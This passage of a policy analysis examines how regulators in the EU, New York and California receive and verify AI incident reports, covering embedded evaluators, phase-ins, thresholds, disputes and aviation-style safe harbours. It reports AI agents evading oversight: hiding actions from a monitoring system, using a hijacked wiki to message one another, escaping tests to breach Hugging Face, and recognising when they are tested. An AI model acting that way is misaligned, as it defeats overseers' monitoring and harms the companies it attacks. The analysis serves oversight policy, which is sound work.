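METR had much deeper access for its second review, with its researchers examining internal data and interviewing employees over about 11 weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the risk becomes high, so officials would want to know about a disputed crossing even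 when everyone agrees that the current risk is low.

Outside review can also improve a report before the public relies on it. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) published a second version of its review to account for changes it expected the company to make to the public text.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can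 redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An earlier pilot at OpenAI gave outside researchers such access. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to study the company's system for monitoring its agents. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A written description of the system would probably not have revealed the flaw, since OpenAI itself apparently did not know about it. The company said it had patched the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

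The pilot also shows how much the terms of publication matter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what the company had redacted.

| Review | What the evaluators could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
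| METR on research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Private report, internal data, interviews | Could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Code, documents and some staff, on company devices | Could redact; evaluators could not disclose it |
| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions, no veto |
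| Four assessors inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within the agreed scope | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |

Under all of these arrangements, regulators see only what the public sees unless the company agrees to share more. The companies chose the evaluators and wrote the terms, and could presumably end the arrangements. A state could make the evaluators' access far more useful by requiring them to send the agency a confidential, unredacted report. Developers might accept this in exchange for shorter written summaries, because evaluators who have seen the evidence do not need a long description of it.

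#### Audits in Illinois and independence

From 2028, Illinois will require audits that check only whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. If the framework promises 50 attempts at each dangerous task, the auditor can check that all 50 were made, but has no mandate to object that 50 is too few or that the testers left the safeguards on. State officials receive the same redacted audit report as the public, so they depend on the auditor's judgement about anything the company has removed.

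On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that California set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the state adopted them, evaluators could measure a company against the state's rules instead of the company's own. The White House accord of September asks companies to hire an external auditor but neither names the auditors nor specifies what they must test, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out.

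Verification is reliable only to the extent that the verifier is independent. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has warned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, which can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). METR takes no payment from developers, but it relies on them for access and free use of their models. Developers may not invite back an evaluator that publishes a harsh report.

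California has begun to address this with two laws that Newsom signed in September. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither law solves the problem as long as developers pick their own evaluators. An agency could instead assign evaluators from the registry and pay them with fees from developers. Evaluators also need legal protection. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not protect them against retaliation, although Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for them.

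### Whether regulators can use what they receive

Detailed evidence is useless to an agency that cannot analyse it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its records for more break-ins like those of early 2026. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work.

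No agency could review such records by hand. It would need its own software, probably including AI models, and preferably it wouldn't rely only on the model under investigation. Even then, having the right to run its own searches on the company's servers would be more useful than receiving the records on hard drives.

The experts who wrote the EU Code's safety chapter asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit. They assumed only five to 15 companies would face the heaviest duties, which would mean seven to 20 staff for each company. They also urged the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying technical staff far more than is usual in government.

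Cal OES starts from a weaker position. LawAI notes that Cal OES and the Attorney General both need specialised expertise, and that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. An official there who finds a serious flaw in a developer's reasoning may be able to do little except ask questions and alert other departments. The office has begun to recruit from the field, and Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, now works there. But another of the study's writers has joined Anthropic and one of the study's advisers has joined OpenAI, so the agency competes with the companies it oversees for the same few people.

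A small team could still do a lot if the reports were short and the checks well chosen. Suppose six large developers each send four internal-use summaries a year, and two specialists spend a week on each summary. That takes 48 person-weeks, or about one full-time job. A thorough 11-week review by a team of four takes another 44. If each person works 46 weeks a year, an agency with the equivalent of two full-time specialists could read every summary and carry out one thorough review, provided it could borrow the extra reviewers for those 11 weeks.

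Each developer would then face a deep review about once every six years, which is too rarely for models that change every few months. The three states will receive similar summaries from mostly the same companies, so they could divide the reading. If each state also funded two specialists, together they would have enough time left for five deep reviews a year. They would first need the legal authority to share internal-use summaries as well as incident reports, and developers would need assurance that all three agencies would protect these documents equally well.

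## Introducing and deepening duties in stages

An agency with two specialists cannot review every kind of report from the day a law takes effect, and a developer needs time to build the procedures for producing those reports. Staging the duties can help both, but people use "staging" for three different arrangements.

In a phase-in, duties begin on different dates. The EU, for example, applied its rules to new general-purpose models in August 2025 but gave providers of older models until August 2027 to comply. In tiering, duties increase as the developer or the model grows, so a company that passes a revenue threshold must produce more documents. In successive reporting, a developer reports the same event several times, adding detail as it learns more.

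Later start dates, higher thresholds and incomplete notices solve different problems. A small company that cannot afford the full set of documents gains little from a later start date, which only delays the same costs by a year. Engineers who do not yet know how an agent escaped need permission to send an incomplete notice, which neither a later start date nor a higher threshold gives them.

### Start dates in the EU and New York

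Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* gives the European dates, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) gives New York's.

| Step | EU, general-purpose models | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed rules final | 10 July 2025 (Code of Practice) | 27 March 2026 (final RAISE Act) |
| Registration portal opens | None | 10 November 2026 |
| Duties begin | 2 August 2025, for new models | 1 January 2027 |
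| Fines possible | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models already on the market | Must comply by 2 August 2027 | Incident duties and safety framework apply from 1 January 2027; no model report unless the developer substantially modifies the model |

The EU has since postponed other parts of the AI Act through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The law moved most duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment or medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, as National Law Review notes.

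New York gives companies time before the duties begin, while the EU gave most of it afterwards. European developers had known the broad duties since 2024, but the Code that explained them appeared only 23 days before they took effect. Developers in New York will have had the final text for nine months. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) describes the weeks between registration and the full duties as a period for companies to adapt. The state's Attorney General also used this period to announce a dedicated AI enforcement unit, on 17 November, according to National Law Review.

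### The gap between duty and enforcement

During the first year of the EU's rules, developers could send imperfect reports and correct them without risking a fine. The AI Office also said it would presume good faith if a company had signed the Code but not yet carried out all of it. A developer unsure what counts as an adequate risk assessment can easily find out by talking to officials.

Officials also gained time to learn. The AI Office held what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" and built the structures it would need for enforcement. The Commission published its template for serious-incident reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The duty to send such reports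 had begun three months earlier, so fining a company for a badly organised report in September would have been hard to defend.

The gap is less useful to officials if they don't hire during it. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the AI Office had 38 people in its safety team just before enforcement began, though the experts behind the Code's safety chapter had asked for 100. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the whole office, subject to the 2027 budget.

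A developer that replaces its leading model every four months can also release three generations in the year before anyone can fine it. Many older models may have lost most of their customers by the time their two-year allowance ends and the duties apply to them. A company might describe a new model as an update to an old one to keep the later deadline.

OpenAI acknowledged responsibility for the Hugging Face breach during such a gap, on 21 July 2026, 12 days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The company notified the AI Office anyway, but officials could not have used those powers to compel answers if it had refused to give them. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the breach with silence.

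The case for a grace period differs between documents. An incident notice takes little preparation and loses most of its value if it arrives late, so legislators can reasonably enforce that duty from the first day. A safety framework or a risk assessment takes months to write well. For these documents, a grace period of one reporting cycle, about three months, would let officials comment on a first attempt without leaving several generations of models outside enforcement.

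### Why duties step up at thresholds

Legislators use computing power as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. More computing usually produces a more capable model, though developers also learn to get more capability from the same amount. Revenue instead indicates whether a company can afford the work. If the full duties cost $3 million a year, they take 0.6% of revenue from a developer earning $500 million and 15% from one earning $20 million.

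Neither number measures danger directly, and both create an abrupt cutoff. New York's revenue test uses revenue from "the preceding calendar year", according to the statute published by the New York State Senate. California uses the same test, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. A developer whose revenue passes $500 million mid-year therefore does not become a large frontier developer that day.

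Take a developer that trains frontier models, has no affiliates and earned $300 million in 2026. Its sales grow quickly in 2027, as the table shows.

| Date | Event | What the developer owes in New York |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2027 | Revenue for the year passes $500 million | Nothing new |
| 1 December 2027 | It releases a model | A basic model report, with items such as languages and intended uses |
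| 31 December 2027 | The year ends with revenue of $900 million | Nothing new |
| 1 January 2028 | It becomes a large frontier developer | A published safety framework and a disclosure statement |
| 10 January 2028 | It releases another model | A model report that also summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments |
| 30 April 2028 | The filing period for the first quarter ends | Its first internal-use summary |

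The delay gives the company four and a half months to prepare, without anyone having to negotiate it. But it also gives the company a reason to release its next model in December instead of January. The public would then learn much less about a model that might be just as dangerous. If revenue fell to $450 million in 2028, the company would keep its full duties until the end of that year.

Some edge cases are harder. A company with annual revenue close to $500 million may not know on 1 January whether it has crossed the threshold, because its accountants have not closed the books. If a business with revenue of $2 billion in 2026 buys control of the developer in July 2027, the developer probably becomes large at once, because the test includes its affiliates' revenue from the previous year. If the developer in the table learns of an incident at noon on 30 December, its 72-hour reporting deadline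 is noon on 2 January. It could perhaps be fined by then, although it could not have been on 30 December.

Later training counts towards the computing threshold, so an existing model can become a frontier model. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls below the threshold, but adding 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. Developers can control computing more precisely than revenue, so they are more likely to stop just below this threshold to avoid the duties.

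A company that signs the EU Code need not publish a summary of its model report if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the Code appeared. Without this condition, a company could make each model slightly riskier and compare it only with the last one. If each of ten successive models were 5% riskier than the one before, risk would rise by 63% in total.

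Risk fits the purpose of reporting better than revenue does, but officials can check a revenue figure in minutes and may need weeks to check a claim about safety. Legislators could use simple thresholds such as revenue to decide which companies must report, and use how much each new model changes the risk to decide how much a company must write about it.

### Reports that follow the first notice

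The EU Code requires a series of reports on each serious incident. After the first notice, a company must send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute. The required information includes the chain of events, the model's part in them, the harm, the repairs and an analysis of the root cause. The company must keep the related documents for at least five years.

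The next table follows a serious cybersecurity breach through this sequence. For comparison, it assumes that the breach also met New York's definition of a critical safety incident and that the developer had grounds for a reasonable belief on the first day.

| Date | EU Code | New York |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer learns of the breach and its model's involvement | Same |
| 4 March | | First notice |
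| 6 March | First notice | |
| 3 April | Update | |
| 1 May | Update | |
| 20 May | The developer resolves the incident | |
| 19 July | Last day for the final report | |

The cells under New York are empty because the statute says a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one. The developer can therefore also leave an early, mistaken account uncorrected. New York gets faster warnings than the EU but has no guarantee of learning the cause. DIGIT could probably require follow-up reports by rule, because the act lists follow-up reporting among the duties DIGIT may consider.

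The European sequence of reports depends heavily on when a company resolves an incident. Under the Code, an incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company chooses those measures and knows when it has adopted them. It can avoid every update by calling the incident resolved after two weeks, though its final report is then due sooner, or it can postpone the final report indefinitely by leaving the incident open and submitting a short update every four weeks.

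An outer limit would prevent the second tactic. The company could be required to give a full account of what it knows six months after its first notice, even if engineers were still working on a repair. Officials could discourage early closure by asking for evidence that the repair works.

Frequent updates also take up time. Each open incident produces 13 updates a year, so ten incidents produce 130, many of which might contain nothing new. The agency could accept a one-line statement that nothing has changed and focus on updates that correct earlier mistakes.

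### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

Officials can also decide how much detail they need by asking questions. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed a reporting system that would work this way (Federal Register, 2024).

1. Each quarter, a company would email BIS if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, was acquiring a very large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
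2. BIS would send questions about the training, the security of the model weights, the results of red-teaming and other safety matters. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it, as many times as necessary.
4. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company would have seven days, and could ask for more time.
5. A company with nothing further to report would say so each quarter. After seven such quarters in a row it could stop.

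A company that sent its notice on 15 April and received questions a week later would have had to answer by 22 May. If BIS had asked for clarification on 29 May, it would have had the reply by 5 June, 51 days after the notice. But the proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions, so a slow agency could have prolonged the process.

The early notice was the most useful part. State officials may first hear of a model when its developer is already using it internally. BIS would have heard of a planned training run up to six months before it began, and could have prepared its questions while the model was still training.

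The system would also have required fairly little work. BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on it, and that no more than 15 companies passed the thresholds. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's work.

The main weakness of BIS's approach was that the information it collected would have depended on what officials knew to ask. An official who did not know that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested would not have asked how a developer had allowed for this. BIS included a broad category for other safety information, but officials would still have needed to know enough to follow up a vague reply.

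The proposal never took effect. It carried out an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. Congress could still adopt the procedure by statute, which would be harder for the next president to cancel than an executive order. The three main bills now before Congress would put their new regulator in the same department as BIS.

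### Escalating when a developer does not cooperate

The Commerce proposal would have applied the same steps to every company. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that an agency should adjust its demands to how each company behaves. They pictured the agency's options as a pyramid. Officials start at the base with persuasion and, if the company keeps refusing to cooperate, move up through warnings and fines towards the loss of its licence. They move back down when the company improves. Most cases should end near the base, because a company that knows it could lose its licence has good reason to settle early.

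European enforcement follows a similar pattern. The European Commission describes dialogue as the AI Office's first choice. If that is not enough, the office can demand information, require access to the model for its own tests, order the company to reduce a risk, impose a fine, or have the model withdrawn from the market. California has far fewer options between an informal question and a lawsuit, which makes it harder for officials there to respond proportionately.

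The obvious objection is that an agency cannot respond to non-cooperation it does not notice. Suppose a vague report benefits a developer by 4 units each quarter, in money saved or embarrassment avoided, and officials who notice the vagueness impose a year of closer scrutiny that does 40 units of harm. If they notice 5% of the time, the average harm is 2 units, so the developer still gains by being vague. They have to notice more than 10% of the time before a frank report is the better choice.

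Officials can also escalate against the wrong company. If they notice 20% of vague reports but mistake 15% of frank ones for evasion, a frank developer loses 6 units on average. A vague one loses 8 but saves 4 by being vague, for a net loss of only 4. With these numbers, officials' detection rate for vague reports would have to exceed their false alarm rate by more than ten percentage points for frankness to be the better choice.

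Escalating against whichever company reports the most incidents would therefore be a serious mistake. Close monitoring turns up more incidents, so officials would be punishing the behaviour they want. They should respond to failures that a frank company can easily avoid, such as a missed deadline, an unanswered question or a test missing from the developer's own records. An official needs no technical knowledge to see that a 14-day deadline has passed, so timed questions like those in the Commerce proposal would make evasion easier to spot.

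The objection still holds for an incident that the developer has hidden completely. To learn of it, officials need another source, such as a victim, an employee, a contractor or a random inspection. New York may gain another source from a research centre at Binghamton University, which will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks, according to The Paypers.

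Escalation also fails if companies doubt that officials will use their strongest powers. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. An AI developer might conclude that the Commission would hesitate to withdraw a major American model. Chloé Touzet of the AI risk nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission to use its powers early.

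That advice can fit with starting from persuasion. The AI Office could discuss a weak risk assessment with a developer for months and still promptly fine a company that ignored a clear deadline. Such a fine would show that the office was willing to act, without requiring it to win a difficult argument about whether a model was safe.

### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below combines these ideas for a large frontier developer under a hypothetical new state law that takes effect on 1 January.

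| When | What the developer does | What the agency can do |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January | Sends a first notice within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that a reportable incident has happened | Seek a fine for a missed notice from the first day |
| Every four weeks after a notice | Sends corrections and new facts, or one line if nothing has changed | Ask questions, with answers due in 14 days |
| 60 days after resolving the incident, or six months after the first notice if that is earlier | Sends a final report on the cause and the repair | Ask for evidence that the repair works, and share the lessons without naming the company |
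| By 30 April | Sends its first internal-use summary | List the faults and allow 14 days to correct them, without a fine |
| From 30 July | Sends a summary every quarter | Seek a fine for a missing or misleading summary |
| After four complete summaries in a row | May send two a year, plus a notice within a week of starting extensive internal use of a much more capable model | Agree to the lighter schedule in writing |
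| After two missed deadlines in a year | Returns to quarterly summaries and opens its test records to a reviewer | Restore the lighter schedule after a year without further failures |
| After concealing an incident | Answers to the Attorney General | Refer the case at once |

A smaller frontier developer would follow only the first three rows, along with the basic model report. On the day it became a large developer, it would get the same single practice round for its internal-use summaries.

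New York could try much of this without a new statute, because a developer needs DIGIT's consent to send fewer than four summaries a year. DIGIT could consent on the condition that the developer answers questions on time and opens its test records if it misses two deadlines. A developer that broke this condition would return to the quarterly schedule, which DIGIT can enforce without proving that the developer hid anything.

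## Preventing and settling disputes over what was owed

Under any schedule, a developer has to decide whether an event belongs in a report and how to describe it, and officials may later disagree with those decisions. Both sides gain by preventing such disputes, because a lawsuit can easily last longer than the model in question stays in use.

### What the parties disagree about

| Question in dispute | Example | Evidence that would help settle it |
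|---|---|---|
| Was the event reportable? | An agent used an outside website without permission, but nobody can show any harm | The legal definition and the facts the developer had when it decided |
| Was the report late? | A developer reports in September what its managers knew in August | Dated messages and records of log searches |
| Was the report misleading? | A report describes monitoring as complete, but it covers 60% of agent sessions | Internal data, and what the people who wrote the report knew |
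| Did the developer have grounds for a redaction? | A developer removes a paragraph about a failed safeguard, citing security | The full text |
| Which authority should have received the report? | A developer reports to a federal agency and assumes that this satisfies the state | The state's written acceptance of the federal standard |

One event can raise several of these questions. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report but would not disclose when. Nobody has explained which legal duty the report was meant to fulfil. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published later that month,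 states that OpenAI did not report the wiki at all. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI owed a report or filed one on time, and press accounts conflict on whether one exists.

An agency could prevent some of this confusion by publishing the date it received each report and the provision under which the developer filed it. Neither fact is likely to reveal a trade secret.

The outcome of a dispute about a misleading report depends heavily on what the developer knew. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York does not penalise a false statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Suppose a developer wrongly reports that it monitors every agent session. The exception probably applies if staff discovered the gap a month after the report, but probably does not if an engineer had told the person drafting it about the gap a week before.

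A dispute about a redaction is easier to settle, because someone can read the redacted text. The parties could agree in advance on an independent reviewer, perhaps from California's new registry of AI auditors. The reviewer would read the full document and tell the agency only whether each redaction was necessary. This would be much quicker than asking a judge.

### Whether OpenAI had to report to the EU

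OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July 2026 hacking incidents before the public knew of their role, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face did enough damage to count as a serious incident, and about whether the AI Act applied to the models.

The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal one it had never released. Four members of the European Parliament, including the Act's lead negotiator Brando Benifei, have argued that current rules do not cover the testing phase, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, quoted in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its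 AI Rules Are Enough*, describes the Act as product legislation centered on placing something on the market.

The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier also said that the Commission can act against a provider during testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The text partly supports this view, because the exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions. However, MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test.

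The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the law better, since an escaped agent does the same damage to a company it attacks whether or not the model is for sale. One of the two models had been released, so the exemption might not have covered it anyway. But a court could find that the wording protects developers during testing.

OpenAI had good reason to report without waiting for an answer. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI had little left to hide. Suppose a doubtful report costs a company €200,000 in staff and legal time, and wrongly failing to file one brings a €15 million fine. Filing is then cheaper if the company thinks its chance of being fined is above 1.3%. Early contact can also earn goodwill. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that Regnier praised OpenAI's "good collaboration" two days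 after the company acknowledged its role.

OpenAI handled another incident differently. In May, its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed this in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had performed harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. The Commission told Euractiv that the company had not filed a formal report. To Euractiv, this suggested that OpenAI may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

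The two cases do not establish OpenAI's motives. If companies report doubtful events mainly when outsiders already know about them, that would explain the contrast. But the Hugging Face breach was also much more serious, and a company cannot report an event it has not noticed.

### Examples and advice before an incident

Officials can prevent some disputes by publishing examples of what they consider reportable. The Commission did this in draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which the AI Act covers in a different article from incidents involving general-purpose models. In one example, an AI system misreads medical data, and a doctor relying on the error makes a decision that harms a patient. The Commission considers this reportable even though the system caused the harm only indirectly, according to Latham & Watkins. Such examples help because many terms in the legal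 definition are vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025).

Guidance is most useful when it gives examples of both incidents that must be reported and incidents that need not be. An agency might decide that a developer need not report an agent that opens a public web page it was told to avoid, but must report one that guesses a password and reads a private file. Officials and developers could then argue about the cases in between.

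Lawyers can also argue that anything missing from a list of examples is not reportable. Few officials in 2024 would have thought to include agents that use an abandoned wiki as a message board. The agency should state that the list is incomplete and add an anonymised example whenever it resolves a new kind of dispute.

A developer could also ask for written advice about its own situation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long advised drug companies this way through formal meetings. A company sends specific questions with background documents, and the FDA replies in writing or at a meeting and issues official minutes within 30 days. Most of this advice does not bind the FDA. But for certain important trials, a company can ask the FDA to agree to the design, and the agency aims to answer within 45 days. Once the trial has begun, the FDA can depart from that agreement only if the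 company consents or if a substantial scientific issue essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness is discovered.

New York's DIGIT could similarly tell developers in advance what they would have to report. In January, a developer might ask whether it would have to report an agent that leaves a test environment and reaches another company's server but reads no private data. If DIGIT said yes in March and this happened in June, the two sides would not need to argue about whether the incident met the definition.

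A developer with 72 hours to report an incident cannot wait 45 days for such advice, so it should file first and ask afterwards. A developer might also describe its situation selectively to get a favourable answer, so DIGIT should be bound by its advice only on the facts the developer disclosed. DIGIT should also publish an anonymised version so that rivals get the same advice. According to Soares, the AI Office has promised providers a "constructive dialogue", but a company can rely more on a written answer than on a conversation.

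### Records, corrections and reports without fault

When a developer decides not to report an event, it should record why. European data-protection law requires companies to document every personal data breach, including those they do not have to report, so that the authority can check their decisions. The AI Act likewise requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents.

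Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that the EU Code of Practice also refers to near misses, which the Act never mentions. Under the Code, a near miss can give a company grounds to reassess its safety framework or update a model report. A company that signs the Code therefore needs a way to track events below the reporting threshold.

A useful record of a decision not to report could fit on one page. It would state what staff knew and when, who made the decision, which part of the legal definition the event did not meet, and what new fact would change the decision. Suppose a developer decides on 10 March not to report an agent's visit to an outside server, because logs show that the agent changed nothing. If the server's owner finds altered files in April, officials can use the record to judge whether the decision was reasonable in March.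 Without the record, they would have to reconstruct the decision from memories and scattered emails.

The same record could help someone suing the company, so staff may write as little as possible or only what supports their decision. An agency can discourage empty or one-sided records by reading a random sample each year and comparing it with the logs. Records also cannot help settle disputes about events that nobody noticed.

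Developers can avoid other disputes by stating how certain they are, for example by labeling each statement in a first notice "confirmed" or "suspected". A company that suspects a software flaw on Monday and finds a contractor's mistake on Friday can then correct its report without appearing to have lied. The agency should keep every version so that a developer can't hide an earlier admission by overwriting it. If writing a full report immediately would interfere with containing the damage, Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and a thorough report after the event is over or when officials ask for one.

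A company may also hesitate because filing looks like a confession. The Code states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the Commission's reporting template makes the same point, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI could therefore file a report without conceding wrongdoing, but the statement does not stop anyone from using the facts in the report. If a developer writes that it left a test network connected to the internet, a plaintiff could use that fact to argue fault, even without an admission.

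### One event and three authorities

Suppose that at noon on Tuesday, 2 March 2027, staff at a large frontier developer establish that an agent escaped the company's control, entered the network of a clinic in Lyon and switched off a machine, seriously injuring a patient. The danger has passed, and the developer already sells the model in Europe. The injury makes the event reportable under the European definition, and also under the state definitions, assuming they apply to injuries abroad. The break-in is also a serious cybersecurity breach, for which the Code sets a shorter deadline than for the injury.

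| Authority | First notice due | Main content | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT, New York | Noon on 5 March | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether the model was in internal use | Optional amendments |
| AI Office, EU | 7 March | What the developer knows about the event, the harm and its response | Update every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |
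| Cal OES, California | 17 March | Same as New York | None on a fixed schedule |

Illinois would add two recipients. If the developer prepared each notice separately, it might tell DIGIT on 5 March that the agent had exploited a software flaw. By 17 March its engineers might have learned that a contractor had left a connection open, and the developer would give Cal OES that explanation instead. Officials who compared the two reports might suspect the developer of misleading one of the offices.

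The developer can avoid this by sending all three authorities the same core notice by noon on 5 March, and every later correction. California would get its notice 12 days early and the AI Office two days early. The developer would have less time to investigate before reporting, but only one account to keep up to date.

A common template would make this easier. The first part could give the facts, including the dates of the event, its detection and the first reasonable belief that it was reportable. A separate page for each law would explain why the event qualifies, and a European annex would cover causes and repairs. Financial regulators have faced the same problem, and in 2025 the Financial Stability Board, an international body, published a common format for reporting operational incidents, from which each authority can choose the items it needs.

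Regulators that share a template still have to settle who may see the answers. According to Davis Polk, DIGIT may share summaries of internal-use assessments as well as incident reports, including with New York's Attorney General. Arnold and Llerena note that other state laws restrict sharing internal-use assessments. The EU may share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it. A developer that wrote a frank analysis for the AI Office would want any such agreement to limit what American officials could do with the analysis.

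#### Accepting a federal report instead

California and New York could reduce the duplication by using their power to accept an equivalent federal standard, which New York would do by regulation. Davis Polk pointed out after the final act passed that no such federal standard existed. The voluntary practices that three federal agencies published in October probably do not qualify as equivalent to New York's mandatory requirements, because developers may refuse to follow them.

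California and New York might also disagree about the same federal rule. If Congress set a seven-day deadline, as in Moran's bill, California could regard it as stricter than its own 15 days, but New York would probably have to reject it as weaker than its 72 hours. A developer would then follow the federal deadline in California and the state deadline in New York. Only a federal deadline of 72 hours or less would clearly satisfy both states, provided the federal definition of an incident was also broad enough.

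A state that accepts a federal standard still has to decide whose interpretation counts. Suppose a federal agency accepts a report as complete, but New York's Attorney General thinks it leaves out a required fact. The developer could then face a state penalty for a report the agency had accepted. The state's regulation could prevent this by making the federal agency's written acceptance final unless the developer misled the agency.

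### Safe harbours

Safe harbours directly address a company's fear that others will use its report against it. Clear rules and good templates do not help much if the company still has that fear.

#### How the aviation system works

In December 1974 a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports, which led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

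1. A pilot who, for example, flies at the wrong altitude sends NASA a report, with their name and contact details on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts can call the pilot with questions. They then return the strip, stamped with the date, and do not keep the pilot's identity.
3. NASA adds the anonymous report to a database and sends out warnings about urgent hazards.
4. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, the pilot can use the strip to prove that they reported it within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension.

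According to TinyFish, the protection excludes criminal offences, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders. Under the FAA's policy, a repeat offender is anyone the agency has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA also passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

Some of these terms would suit AI developers. The ten-day condition would reward fairly prompt reporting without penalising a company for discovering an event late. Anthropic notified the Philadelphia police nine days after finding its model's false tip, so it would have met the condition by one day if notice to the police had counted.

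The exclusions for repeat and deliberate violations would also need changes. A pilot may go five years without a violation, but a developer that runs millions of agent sessions probably will not, so excluding repeat offenders would soon leave every large developer unprotected. That exclusion should apply only when a company has failed to repair a fault it already reported. The exclusion for deliberate violations should apply only when the developer intended the violation itself. OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, but it apparently did not intend to let the models out.

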